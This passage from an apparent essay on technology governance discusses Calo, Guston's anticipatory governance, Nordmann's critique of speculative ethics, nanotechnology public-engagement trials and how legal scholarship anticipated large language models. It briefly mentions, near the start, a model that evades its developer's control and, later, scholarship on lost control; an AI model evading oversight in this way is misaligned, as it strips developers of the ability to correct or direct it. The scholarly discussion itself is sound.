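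- A rule may lose its point because the practice behind it has disappeared.

Sorting legal problems by type is a better guide than asking what LLMs essentially are, because each type calls for a different response. Legal uncertainty may need only a good test case, whereas a missing rule needs legislation. Sorting helps less when the danger comes from the technology itself, as with a model that evades its developer's control, because a rule for each activity would come too late.

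Calo has moved in the same direction. His *Law and Technology* (2025) gives lawyers a step-by-step method for analysing any new technology, and draws on scholars who study how technology and society shape each other. He also rejects the belief that technology is inevitable or beyond the reach of law. A general method is less exposed to Balkin's criticism than Calo's 2015 list of robots' qualities was, but it is harder to test because it makes no predictions.

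### Preparing without predicting

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State, drew a different lesson from Collingridge. In *Understanding "Anticipatory Governance"* (2014), he described a society-wide capacity to manage new technologies while people still can. It has three main parts. Foresight means working through several plausible futures rather than relying on one. Engagement means involving the public before opinions are fixed. Integration means bringing social scientists and humanists into the laboratory. A scenario can therefore be useful even if it never happens, provided people learn something from rehearsing it.

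The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann had already criticized much of this kind of thinking in *If and Then* (2007). He noticed that discussions of nanotechnology often began with a possibility and ended by treating it as an urgent fact. For example, if scientists could one day enhance the human brain, we would face a crisis of equality, so we must deal with that crisis now. Nordmann worried that ethical attention is scarce, and that people who devote it to implausible futures neglect what laboratories are actually doing. Calo made a similar complaint in 2017 about the attention given to catastrophic AI.

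The eight cases partly support Nordmann's preference for near-term questions. Lawyers spent time on the European Parliament's "electronic persons" that they could have spent on chatbots that make promises to customers, and Chesney and Citron were least reliable when they imagined what a forger could do to an election. But some speculative work held up well. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski wrote about thinking machines that did not exist, and their argument about listeners suited LLMs better than most work on real search engines did. Scherer's discussion of lost control anticipated part of a California statute. Keeping to the near term also did not guarantee foresight, since We Robot's organisers did so deliberately and received a great many papers about drones.

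Most of the speculation that proved useful was about what an existing rule assumed, such as whether free speech needs a human speaker. People could benefit from the answers without new legislation. Nordmann's objection is much stronger against arguments for immediate action based on something that might happen.

Anticipatory governance also had its best-funded trial in nanotechnology. From 2005 the US National Science Foundation funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State, directed by Guston. In 2008 the centre and its partners brought together about 75 members of the public at six places around the country to discuss using nanotechnology to enhance human beings. The participants learned a good deal and became less confident that the benefits would outweigh the risks.

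Erik Fisher's related programme put a social scientist or humanist in a laboratory for about twelve weeks to ask researchers about their decisions as they made them. Fisher and his colleagues reported that some researchers changed their experiments or safety practices as a result.

The people who ran the programmes did most of these evaluations, and they measured changes in the participants, not the accuracy of forecasts. Accuracy would have been hard to score. The most dramatic scenarios, such as tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume the planet, never happened, and much of the field went on to produce better coatings, sunscreens and electronics.

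Legal scholars, by contrast, made claims that outsiders could check and that could later be tested against large language models. But We Robot brought lawyers and engineers together for only a few days a year, far less time than Fisher's twelve-week laboratory placements. A lawyer who had spent twelve weeks with the people training GPT-2 would have seen it produce fabricated claims every day.
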